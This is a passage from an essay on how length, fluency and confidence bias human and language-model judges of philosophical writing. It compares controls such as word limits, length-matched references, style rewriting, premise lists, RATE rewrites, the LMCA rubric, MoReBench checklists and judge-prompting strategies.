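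The voters and their questions are a further problem for philosophy. According to Arena's *FAQ*, voters include AI enthusiasts, students, researchers and everyday users, and they vote on answers to whatever they ask. Someone who wants a recipe and someone assessing an objection to contractualism have different reasons to like or dislike a long answer. A correction could match these voters perfectly and still remove the credit a philosopher would give for a well-answered objection.

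Checking a correction against philosophers' ratings would be better, but the philosophers might overvalue length too. Essays on decision theory problems with known answers would provide a partial check that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Raters would score the essays without seeing the answers. A good correction should then make it easier to tell from the scores which essays defend the right answer, and a correction that made it harder would probably be removing real differences in merit.

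## Equalizing the texts before they are judged

A statistical correction adjusts a score after somebody has read a long or polished text. The alternative is to change what they read, so that the texts differ less in the first place. There are four common ways to do this:

| Control | What goes in | What it holds fixed | Bias it targets | What it may destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | The question and a permitted range | Length, roughly | Length | Qualifications and replies to objections |
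| Length matching | A finished answer and a rival of similar length | The difference in length | Length | Credit for using extra space well |
| Style normalization | Every finished answer | Vocabulary, formatting and tone | Fluency, partly confidence | Exact wording, including flaws in the argument |
| Premise list | Every finished argument | Layout and sentence form | All three, partly | Examples, and the line between what the author said and left out |

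### Word limits

A maximum word count is easy to impose and lets the author decide what to cut, but it doesn't make answers equally long. Under Aharoni and colleagues' 600-character cap, GPT-4's explanations were still 25% longer than the students'. If raters add 5 points for each doubling of length, as in the earlier invented example, a 400-word answer gains 5 points over a 200-word one, though both obey a 400-word limit. Requiring 380 to 400 words would shrink the largest possible advantage to about 0.4 points, but anyone with a good two-line counterexample would have to pad it.

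A word limit doesn't equalize polish, and it could make prose more assertive. An author who is a few words over can delete "usually" or "in most cases" and the sentence will still read well.

### Comparing answers of similar length

AlpacaEval compares every answer with the same reference answer, whatever its length. Hu and colleagues, who trace length bias mainly to information mass, built a version called AdapAlpaca that chooses a reference of similar length to the answer. GPT-4 wrote the references in five 200-word bands, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. AdapAlpaca compares a 150-word answer with the reference from the lowest band and a 500-word answer with the one from the middle band.

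The table shows win rates for three sets of GPT-4's own answers. For the "enhanced" set, the prompt asked for detail, relevance and logic.

| Answers | Usual reference | Usual reference, corrected by regression | Matched reference | Matched reference, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced | 70.2% | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

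Matching also changed a ranking. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of the open model TÜLU 2, each with and without training on preferences. The smallest model with this training had a higher win rate against the usual reference answers than the largest model without it (8.3% to 7.3%), and its answers were about 54% longer. Against references matched for length, the larger model led by 10.9% to 9.0%. The other four models kept their places.

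Hu and colleagues prefer matching to regression because the judge model's win rates were within about a point of people's with matching, but 7 to 24 points away with regression. This comparison is unfair to regression, because its results were compared with those of people who had judged answers of unequal length and may have overvalued length themselves.

Matching has its own problem. Short answers get weaker opponents, since GPT-4's shortest reference answers usually lost to its ordinary ones. If the 150-word objection to hedonism and the 400-word version that also answers a reply each compete with a similar argument of their own length, both may win half the time, and the longer version gets no credit for answering the reply. Matching works better when the two texts are already about the same length. The version that answers the reply can then beat the padded one, as it should in a fair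 comparison.

The bands are also so wide that answers of 210 and 390 words count as a match. Narrower bands would help, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that making an answer fit a given length can change its meaning or quality.

### Rewriting every answer in one style

In style normalization, one language model rewrites all the answers in the same style, such as plain prose without headings. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used it to study why judge models favour their own answers. When another model rewrote both competitors' answers in the same "attractive" style, a measure of this favouritism fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The remaining favouritism may be due to content, or to traces of the original style that survived the rewriting.

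The most careful test comes from outside philosophy. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used complaints by customers of US financial companies. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, to sound like writers who differed in age, education, location and social status. GPT-4o-mini then decided what remedy the customer should get, and was slightly more generous when the writer sounded college-educated or well-off. When GPT-4o-mini first rewrote all 36 versions of 500 complaints into one plain and polite style, these two gaps shrank by 94% and 87%. Its decisions remained about as sensitive to the facts.

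With a different decision model, however, the same rewriting turned a slight advantage for complaints that sounded older or college-educated into a slight disadvantage. The rewriting also did not make decisions about individual complaints detectably more consistent. Priest suggests that this is because the models are sensitive to wording, and every rewrite is a new wording.

An argument is probably harder to preserve than facts about a bank charge when a model edits a text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), three language models edited 86 student essays on self-driving cars. One student wrote that since the perks don't outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, removed the "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion.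 The models saw an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged them to change more, and current models may be more careful.

A milder instruction doesn't solve the problem. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 features of style in personal narratives before and after language models revised them. The instruction to "rewrite" changed these features by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and "improve" changed them by 1.11. Telling the models to preserve the author's voice only partly reduced the changes.

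*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. A model rewrites two competing responses in the same style, then checks that everything outside the marked answers is identical. This works well if the answers are "true" and "false", but nearly everything in a philosophical essay is part of the answer, so there is little left to make identical.

### Reducing an essay to premises and a conclusion

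Rewriting an argument as a numbered list of premises removes most of what a rater could like about the prose. It also makes weak steps easier to find, as it did with the Aunt Dahlia argument. But authors leave a lot unsaid, and whoever writes the list has to decide how to fill it in.

In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns arguments into lists of premises and ran it on 3,175 texts from debate handbooks, newspapers and language models. The lists averaged about eight premises, and 41% of the premises, or about three per list, were only implicit in the original texts.

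Some additions guarantee that the argument looks valid. If an argument is not deductive, one can add the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." The conclusion then follows, however weak the original inference was, but the weakness is now in the added premise, where a rater may not look for it.

Ryu and colleagues also found many errors in an earlier system. It recast 80.6% of inductive arguments, which offer evidence without claiming proof, as deductive ones. It misrepresented a premise in 44.2% of its lists, for example by turning a claim that one medicine reduces cold symptoms into a claim about all medicines. It left essential premises out of 20.0% of the lists and included unnecessary ones in 48.3%.

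Even a good list can make an argument look better than it is. For checking such lists, *ReviewScore* (2025) instructs a model to "prefer the strongest sensible reading of ambiguous passages". This is good advice for learning from an argument but bad for scoring one, because an author who wrote something vague gets credit for the best thing it could have meant.

### Rewriting as a way to measure bias

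Researchers can also use rewriting to measure how biased a judge is. They change one feature of a text, have the judge score both versions, and average the difference over many texts.

The difficulty is that a language model rarely changes only one thing. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then told GPT-4o to change how each review began and nothing else. It fixed the typos anyway. One review rose from −7.6 to −5.6 on a reward model's scale, so a single rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs

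−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 points.

Their method, RATE, rewrites the text a second time to restore the original feature. The review started with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives

−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0,

which is the right answer. For length, RATE makes a short text longer and then shorter again, and calculates

R(x, longer(y)) − R(x, shorter(longer(y))).

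For a text y that starts out long, the method shortens it, then lengthens the shortened version. It subtracts the shortened version's score from the re-lengthened version's score, R(x, longer(shorter(y))) − R(x, shorter(y)), and averages these differences over all the texts. It never uses the original's score, because the original is the only version the rewriter hasn't tidied up.

One of Reber and colleagues' examples is a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives, which scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version added explanations and scored 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened that version, the result scored 0.163. Comparing the original list with the longer version gives a length effect of 0.040, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives 0.010. About three quarters of the apparent effect came from changes that remained after the shortening.

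For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how it was measured. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with this method cost only about $60.

Besides assuming that effects add up, RATE assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Fixing typos satisfies this, since GPT-4o does it every time. But suppose a model lengthens an objection to hedonism by answering a reply, then shortens it by removing that answer. Only the long version has the better reasoning, so RATE's estimate of length bias includes the effect of that reasoning. A philosopher using RATE would have to make sure that the longer versions add no new reasons.

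### What rewriting experiments have found

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to create pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Each feature was tested on 100 questions, and three people judged every pair. The study then tested four reward models and three judge models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

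The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. On average, their choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models' choices differed from people's least often for lists (about 15% of pairs), because people liked lists too. They differed on more than half of the pairs that varied jargon or vagueness. The result for vagueness is worrying for philosophy, because an answer that vaguely mentions many considerations is harder to refute than one that relies on a single argument.

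Bharadwaj and colleagues give a sample pair of answers meant to differ in length, which shows how hard it is to vary only one feature. The short answer says that regular exercise "reduces stress". The long one specifies at least 30 minutes a day, refers to "cortisol levels associated with stress" instead of just stress, and says readers "may experience" the benefits. The long answer also has more information, more jargon and a hedge, so a preference for either answer could have causes other than length.

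Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these features. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose for lists and flattery.

More recent studies extend these tests but do not always prevent accidental changes. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes rewrites that raise or lower confidence and hedging, which would be useful for philosophy. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses an older set of rewrites meant to change only formatting or references, and reports that they can also rephrase or expand the answer.

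Which biases a test can detect also depends on which answer the researchers rewrite. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made only the worse answers wordier. A small judge model's consistency was 73.9% when it gave a verdict immediately and 83.5% when it reasoned first. But this test can't detect a bias *against* wordiness. Lukassen and colleagues found that bias in newer models only by padding the better answers.

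### Testing the controls on one argument

Here is an invented argument about free will and punishment, in 37 words:

> Suppose that causes from before our birth settle everything we do. Then thieves could not have done otherwise. So they do not deserve to suffer, and it is wrong to punish them unless doing so protects other people.

Under a 30-word limit, it might become:

> If causes from before our birth settle everything we do, thieves could not have done otherwise. So they do not deserve to suffer, and it is wrong to punish them.

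The short version reads well but omits a necessary qualification, so locking up a violent thief to keep others safe is a counterexample to it but not to the original.

Length matching would leave the argument unchanged and compare it with another of about 37 words. The second argument would also be too short to answer objections, so the comparison couldn't show whether the first needed to answer them.

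The original also has a gap. It moves from "could not have done otherwise" to "do not deserve to suffer" without explanation, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt is famous for examples that challenge this step. Imagine a thief whose accomplice would have forced him to steal if he had hesitated, but who never hesitated. He couldn't have avoided the theft, yet he still seems to deserve blame. Now suppose a model polishes the middle of the argument:

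> Their thefts were never truly up to them, and nobody deserves to suffer for what was never up to them.

Frankfurt's example refutes the original claim but not the revised one, because the willing thief's theft does seem to have been up to him. The model was supposed to improve only the style, but it also repaired the reasoning.

A premise list changes the argument in another way:

1. If causes from before our birth settle everything we do, thieves could not have done otherwise.
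2. Nobody deserves to suffer for what they could not have avoided.
3. It is wrong to punish people who do not deserve to suffer, unless this protects others.
4. So if causes from before our birth settle everything we do, it is wrong to punish thieves unless this protects others.

The author never stated premises 2 and 3. A rater who would have marked the original down for that gap can't find it here. Another rater might reject premise 2 because of Frankfurt's example and mark the author down for a principle the author might not accept.

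### Checking the rewritten texts

Someone who did not do the rewriting and does not know how either version scored should check that the argument is unchanged. For philosophy, this means listing the claims, the steps between them and the qualifications in each version, then comparing the lists. This would reveal the missing "unless" in the argument about thieves.

Priest had two language models check the 36 restyled versions of the complaints for changes that could affect the remedy. Claude Opus 5.5 found such changes in 3.3% of them and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, and their agreement on which ones had changed was only slightly better than chance. Both had caught at least 98% of the changes that Priest made on purpose, but those were large, such as adding a documented bank error. Catching them is weak evidence that a checker would notice if "could not have done otherwise" were replaced with "up to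 them". A test for philosophical text should include deliberate changes that small.

Ryu and colleagues check whether each premise in a list is accurate, whether any is unnecessary, and whether any essential premise is missing. Marking the premises that the author didn't state would also help, because a rubric could then include a rule for whether they earn credit.

Different raters should then score the original and the rewritten version. Suppose the original argument about thieves gets 0.50 and the polished version gets 0.75, but the checker finds that the polishing also repaired the reasoning. If raters give 0.65 to a version that makes the same repair in the author's own plain style, then 0.15 of the gain comes from better reasoning and only 0.10 from polish. Without the check, a researcher might attribute the whole 0.25 to fluency bias.

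Discarding every pair in which the rewrite changed the argument would bias the sample. Arguments that depend on an exact qualification are the easiest to damage, so the remaining pairs will contain too many simple arguments. If one model qualifies its arguments more carefully than another, it will also lose more of its best work. It is better to repair the rewrites by hand where possible, and to report how many pairs each model lost.

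## Rubrics, instructions and training for judges

The remaining controls change how people and models judge, rather than changing the texts or the scores. They include better rubrics, different instructions, different judges and extra training. The rubric for LMCA, the dataset of rated critiques, deserves the most attention because Cooper and colleagues wrote it for philosophy and several of its rules concern length, fluency or confidence.

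### The LMCA rubric

Raters give each critique seven scores, all from 0 to 1:

- Centrality is how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, with more weight on the statements that matter most to it.
- Clarity is how precisely a reader can pin down the meaning after some effort.
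- Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing to the argument.
- Single issue is 1 for a critique that makes one objection and 0 for one that makes several independent objections.
- Overall is the quality of the critique, all things considered.

Strength times centrality measures how far the critique refutes the position as a whole. If the product is 0.25, someone who was certain of the position should now be 75% confident in it. Raters start from this product when they choose the overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material.

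An assertive tone can't raise the strength score. If the reasons are the same, a critique gets the same strength score whether it concludes that a claim is wrong or only that it may not hold. The wording can affect correctness, because the bolder conclusion may be false when the cautious one is true.

Judges should also give little credit for polish. Clarity is a matter of precise meaning, so a dense but rigorous proof can score 1 for clarity. A complaint that a position ignores "the nuanced complexities of the issue" adds nothing to a critique if the critic never names those complexities.

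Wordiness alone does not count as dead weight, so the padded 400-word version of the Bruno objection would get the same scores as the 150-word original on the first six dimensions. Only the overall score might fall, because raters may take waffle into account there and decide how much to penalize it. Padding should never raise a score.

Long critiques have more to gain from extra arguments. Adding a failed argument should usually leave strength times centrality unchanged, even if nine tenths of the critique is wrong, and failed arguments don't count as dead weight. Suppose a critic of hedonism has four arguments:

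1. Bruno's life went worse than Albert's although it felt the same.
2. Most philosophers reject hedonism.
3. Hedonism tells everyone to be selfish.
4. Nobody can measure pleasure, so it can't be what makes a life go well.

Only the argument about Bruno is any good. An appeal to authority earns no strength under the rubric, hedonism about well-being doesn't tell anyone how to treat other people, and something can matter even if nobody can measure it. A rater might give these scores:

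| Score | Bruno alone | Selfishness alone | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Correctness | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Clarity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Overall | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

A critic who knows that the Bruno argument is the best loses 0.15 by adding the others. But a critic who can't tell, and picks one argument at random, can expect only 0.60 / 4 = 0.15. Submitting all four raises that to 0.45. To remove the incentive to submit all four, raters would have to mark the long critique below 0.15. The rubric's example of a heavy penalty, which lowers a perfect refutation in a bad text from 1.0 to 0.5, halves the score. The same penalty here would still leave 0.30.

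The long critique does contain a real problem for hedonism, so this isn't quite length bias. But knowing which of your arguments is good is part of reasoning well, and the overall score barely measures it. Researchers could ask for only one objection, or compare only critiques with a single-issue score of 1.

Vague critiques cause a different problem. Cooper and colleagues found it hard to decide how much credit to give a critique that points toward a good objection without spelling it out. They say language models sometimes seem to make a correct point by accident, then show in the next sentences that they haven't understood it. A charitable rater may supply the missing argument, especially if it is simple and obvious. The team suggests using more positions that only a detailed critique can answer, because it is harder to read a sophisticated argument into a text that doesn't contain one.

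It is unclear how much the detailed rules help judge models. Claude Opus 4 went through all seven dimensions before it endorsed the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument. It matched the experts exactly on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue. But it gave 0.9 for strength, where the experts gave 0.00, 0.00 and 0.10, and 1.0 for correctness, where they gave 0.00, 0.00 and 0.20. The separate scores make the model's mistake easy to locate, but they didn't prevent it.

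For their main ranking of models in 2025, Cooper and colleagues gave the judge models only a version of the instructions for the overall score, which don't mention confidence. The ranking therefore can't show whether the rule about confidence works.

### Checklists of moral considerations

A checklist replaces a few graded scores with many yes-or-no questions. *MoReBench* (2025) uses this method for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma, with weights from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critically important point. In one dilemma, an AI chess tutor must decide whether to give students less help. Under one criterion, the answer should consider that students whose thinking is stunted will do worse in tournaments.

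A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Meeting a positive criterion earns its weight, and so does avoiding a fault. Ignoring the minus signs,

score = 100 × (weight earned) / (total weight).

The researchers knew that longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so they report two scores. MoReBench-Regular is the score above, with no adjustment for length. MoReBench-Hard multiplies it by 1,000 and divides by the average length of the model's answers in characters. These are the results for some models' final answers:

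| Model | Average characters | Regular | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 5,995 | 77.6 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6,398 | 75.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4,019 | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2,274 | 65.5 | 28.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,069 | 63.4 | 30.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4 came last of 14 models on the Regular score and first on the Hard score. Under the Hard formula, an answer twice as long needs twice the Regular score to do equally well, whereas a regression would estimate how much length affects the score. Faults carry about a tenth of the total weight, so a model that answered "Maybe" to every dilemma would get a Regular score of about 10 for avoiding them. Its Hard score would be about 10 × 1,000 / 5 = 2,000, while no real model scored above 31 for its final answers.

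The checklist measures more than length. Experts wrote analyses of about 500 words each on 30 dilemmas and deliberately made some of them poor or mediocre. Scores differed significantly between the poor, mediocre and good analyses. But the two groups of good analyses, which argued for opposite conclusions, averaged only 53 and 55 out of 100. Every model's final answers averaged higher on the Regular score, although over more dilemmas.

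The models may reason better than the experts, but the gap may also reflect how each writes. A chatbot often touches on many considerations briefly, while an expert who spends 500 words defending one conclusion probably won't mention all 23 points. Length alone can't explain the gap, because 500 words is about 3,000 characters, which is longer than Claude Sonnet 4's average answer.

MoReBench found almost no correlation between models' scores for written reasoning on its benchmark and their scores on tests of maths, code and general knowledge. The paper concluded that progress in technical subjects has not fully carried over to moral reasoning. Whether that is right depends partly on whether a checklist measures moral reasoning well.

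### Listing considerations and reasoning about them

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the conclusion is too pessimistic. They asked language models to write at least 20 criteria for judging an answer to a dilemma, as MoReBench's experts had been asked to do. A judge model then checked how many of the experts' criteria each model's list covered. The table compares this coverage with the scores for the models' ordinary answers to the same 100 dilemmas.

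| Model | List of criteria | Open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

On average, the three frontier models scored 15 points higher than the four small ones on their answers but only 3 points higher on their lists. LLaMA 3.1 8B even covered more of the experts' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

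The two columns aren't strictly comparable. A list gets credit for covering the same point as the expert's criterion, even if it describes the point as a fault, while an answer has to satisfy the criterion. The prompt sets a minimum number of items and no maximum, irrelevant items don't lower the score, and neither column is adjusted for length.

If a very small model can list 81% of what experts look for, then a checklist that rewards naming considerations gives credit for something that takes little reasoning. A model might raise its MoReBench score by adding a list of considerations to its answer. Zhu and Lazar scored the lists by a different rule, so their results don't show whether this would work.

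Zhu and Lazar's reading is more favourable to the models. They think the lists show that models can identify what matters morally, and that an open-ended question doesn't bring out everything they know. A good analysis follows one line of thought and leaves many considerations out, so an omission is weak evidence of incompetence. They also recognize that organizing considerations into a sound argument is a different ability from listing them, and that checklists can't fully test whether an answer is logically coherent. Small models may well know what matters in these dilemmas, but if so, the lists test knowledge and don't show which model reasons best.

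Across 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 considerations that only the models listed and 2,542 that only the experts listed, a ratio of 2.26. Longer lists probably explain some of this difference. In another sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and the experts wrote 23. GPT-5.4 also had the highest ratio of the 11 models, at 4.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many criteria as the experts and had the lowest ratio, at 1.63. Nearly half of the considerations that only the models listed were about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, which would fit almost any dilemma.

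They also argue that the experts' criteria are often too specific. MoReBench's instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria for the 500 public dilemmas broke this rule, and two models rewrote them. One criterion originally required the answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version requires only that it address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating. After the rewriting, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

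The original criterion about precedent seems too narrow, since a good answer could easily leave it out. But general criteria are also easier to satisfy with a passing mention. In another dilemma, the head of a research team must decide whether to retract a disputed paper. An expert's criterion requires the answer to consider the legal consequences and explain how they affect the reasoning, while the matching model-written criterion requires it only to acknowledge the legal risks. DeepSeek V3.2's answer met the model's criterion and failed the expert's. Zhu and Lazar see such extra conditions as needless obstacles, but a rubric meant to measure reasoning should give credit for explaining how the legal risks affect the decision.

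### Nine strategies for less biased judge models

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge model:

- a minimal prompt, as the baseline
- judging twice with the answers in swapped order, and declaring a tie if the verdicts conflict
- a majority vote of three runs of the same model
- votes from models by different companies
- a rubric with five criteria
- step-by-step reasoning before the verdict
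- a reference answer for comparison
- two combinations of these

The more successful combination used the rubric and step-by-step reasoning together, and judged each pair in both orders.

In the test of markdown against plain prose, the judge models saw each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first answer would cancel out. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown most consistently, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but most of the bias remained.

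Soumik also measured how often the judge models agreed with people on 400 ordinary comparisons. The table shows this agreement and the preference for longer text under three of the strategies.

| Judge model | Agreement: minimal | Agreement: step by step | Agreement: combined | Length: minimal | Length: step by step | Length: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
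| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |

The combined strategy raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama 3.3. The rubric alone changed agreement by at most about 2 points.

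Higher agreement with people doesn't mean less bias. The combined strategy increased Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown but moved four of the five models towards longer text. The changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 are small for a test with 50 pairs, but GPT-4o went from nearly neutral to clearly preferring longer text. A model that has to write out its reasons may find more to praise in a longer answer.

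A second set of 200 pairs is more like the Aunt Dahlia case, because the worse answer in each pair has superficially attractive features. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on these from 74.0% to 87.0%. The combined strategy lowered Llama 3.3's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Calling a tie when two verdicts conflict makes sense for answers of about equal quality, but one answer in each of these pairs was clearly better.

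None of this text was philosophical, and the bias varied greatly by subject. With the minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred markdown in every maths pair but showed no preference in creative writing. Researchers would therefore have to test a judge model on philosophical text to measure its bias there.

### One rubric or many criteria

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study by the research organization RAND, compared five ways to use a rubric:

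- giving the judge model the whole rubric in one prompt
- having a model rewrite the rubric first
- having a program search for better wording
- scoring each item on a list separately and adding up the results
- splitting the rubric into a tree of weighted criteria

They tested these methods with five models on four kinds of material that experts had graded. The closest to philosophy was a set of 235 argumentative essays by school students.

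Using the whole rubric in one prompt worked best. Splitting the rubric into a tree was consistently worse, even though the researchers used an algorithm to find the best weights. Scoring items separately, which is close to MoReBench's method, had no consistent advantage, though it may help with small models or long lists.

In the report's main result, judge models given the whole rubric in one prompt had an average error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline's. But the baseline used the same kind of prompt with a different model, usually an older one trained specifically for grading, so the result shows that the newer general models were better judges and doesn't measure the benefit of a simple prompt.

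The results count against adding up many small scores, as MoReBench does, but less clearly against LMCA's rubric, whose raters score each dimension and then judge overall quality separately. With that separate judgment, raters can ignore three bad objections to hedonism, but good prose can also sway them.

### Does reasoning make judge models more accurate?

Cooper and colleagues found that switching on models' extended reasoning made little difference on LMCA, although they blame Claude Opus 4's mistake on too little thought. Claude Opus 4.1's average ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The prompt had already told every model to think step by step, so this tested only the effect of extra reasoning.

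Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train extended reasoning mainly on maths and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. They also found that showing a model worked examples can make it reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes.

The results on moral text are mixed too. To choose a judge, MoReBench compared models' decisions about whether answers met the criteria with an expert's. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement. The GPT-5 models used minimal or high reasoning, and the others had reasoning off or on.

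| Judge model | Minimal or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76.5 | 76.6 |

Reasoning helped the smallest GPT-5 model most and made three other models slightly worse. There was little room for improvement, because a second human expert scored only 74.9 by the same measure. Both tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether reasoning reduces the effect of length, polish or confidence on judgments of philosophical text. All the models tested date from 2025.

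### Warnings, experts, panels and training

The easiest control is to tell judges to ignore style. Soumik recommends this for formatting but did not test it. Lukassen and colleagues gave every judge model a warning about length, so we can't tell from their results whether it reduced a preference for long answers, had no effect, or caused the newer models' bias against padding. LMCA's rule about confidence is a similar warning for philosophers, and its effect is also unknown because nobody rated the same critiques without it.

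Expert raters are the best-tested option for philosophy, because both LMCA and MoReBench depend on them. Experts benefit from double-checking their ratings. On the 52 critiques that several people rated, Emery Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 away from the group's final average, and 0.077 away after double-checking. Seeing the judge models' ratings seemed to add little. But Cooper and colleagues say their own intuitions influenced how they rated thought experiments, and that other raters might have produced different results.

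Panels reduce noise, but they can make a shared bias worse. Suppose each of five judges has a 60% chance of preferring a polished bad critique to a plain good one. If they judge independently and the majority wins, the bad critique wins 68% of the time. Mixing different models helps only if their biases point in opposite directions. Soumik's five judge models had an average preference of +0.18 for longer text and +0.53 for markdown, so a panel of all five would probably still have both biases. Soumik cites one study in which diverse panels were more reliable and another in which having more judges amplified some biases. On philosophy, the LMCA raters' long discussions are a kind of panel in which, unlike in a vote among judge models, one person can point out a mistake to the others.

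Fine-tuning a judge model, or training it further for a particular task, greatly reduced the number of worthless critiques it overrated on LMCA. Earlier results for specialized judges are less encouraging. RAND's older grading models were less accurate than general ones, and assertive wording misled Prometheus 7B, a model from the same family, more easily than any other model in Zhou and colleagues' test. Training on human ratings can also teach a model the raters' biases. If Emery Cooper slightly prefers assertive critiques, a judge model trained on her ratings will probably learn to prefer them too, and its scores will then match hers more closely.
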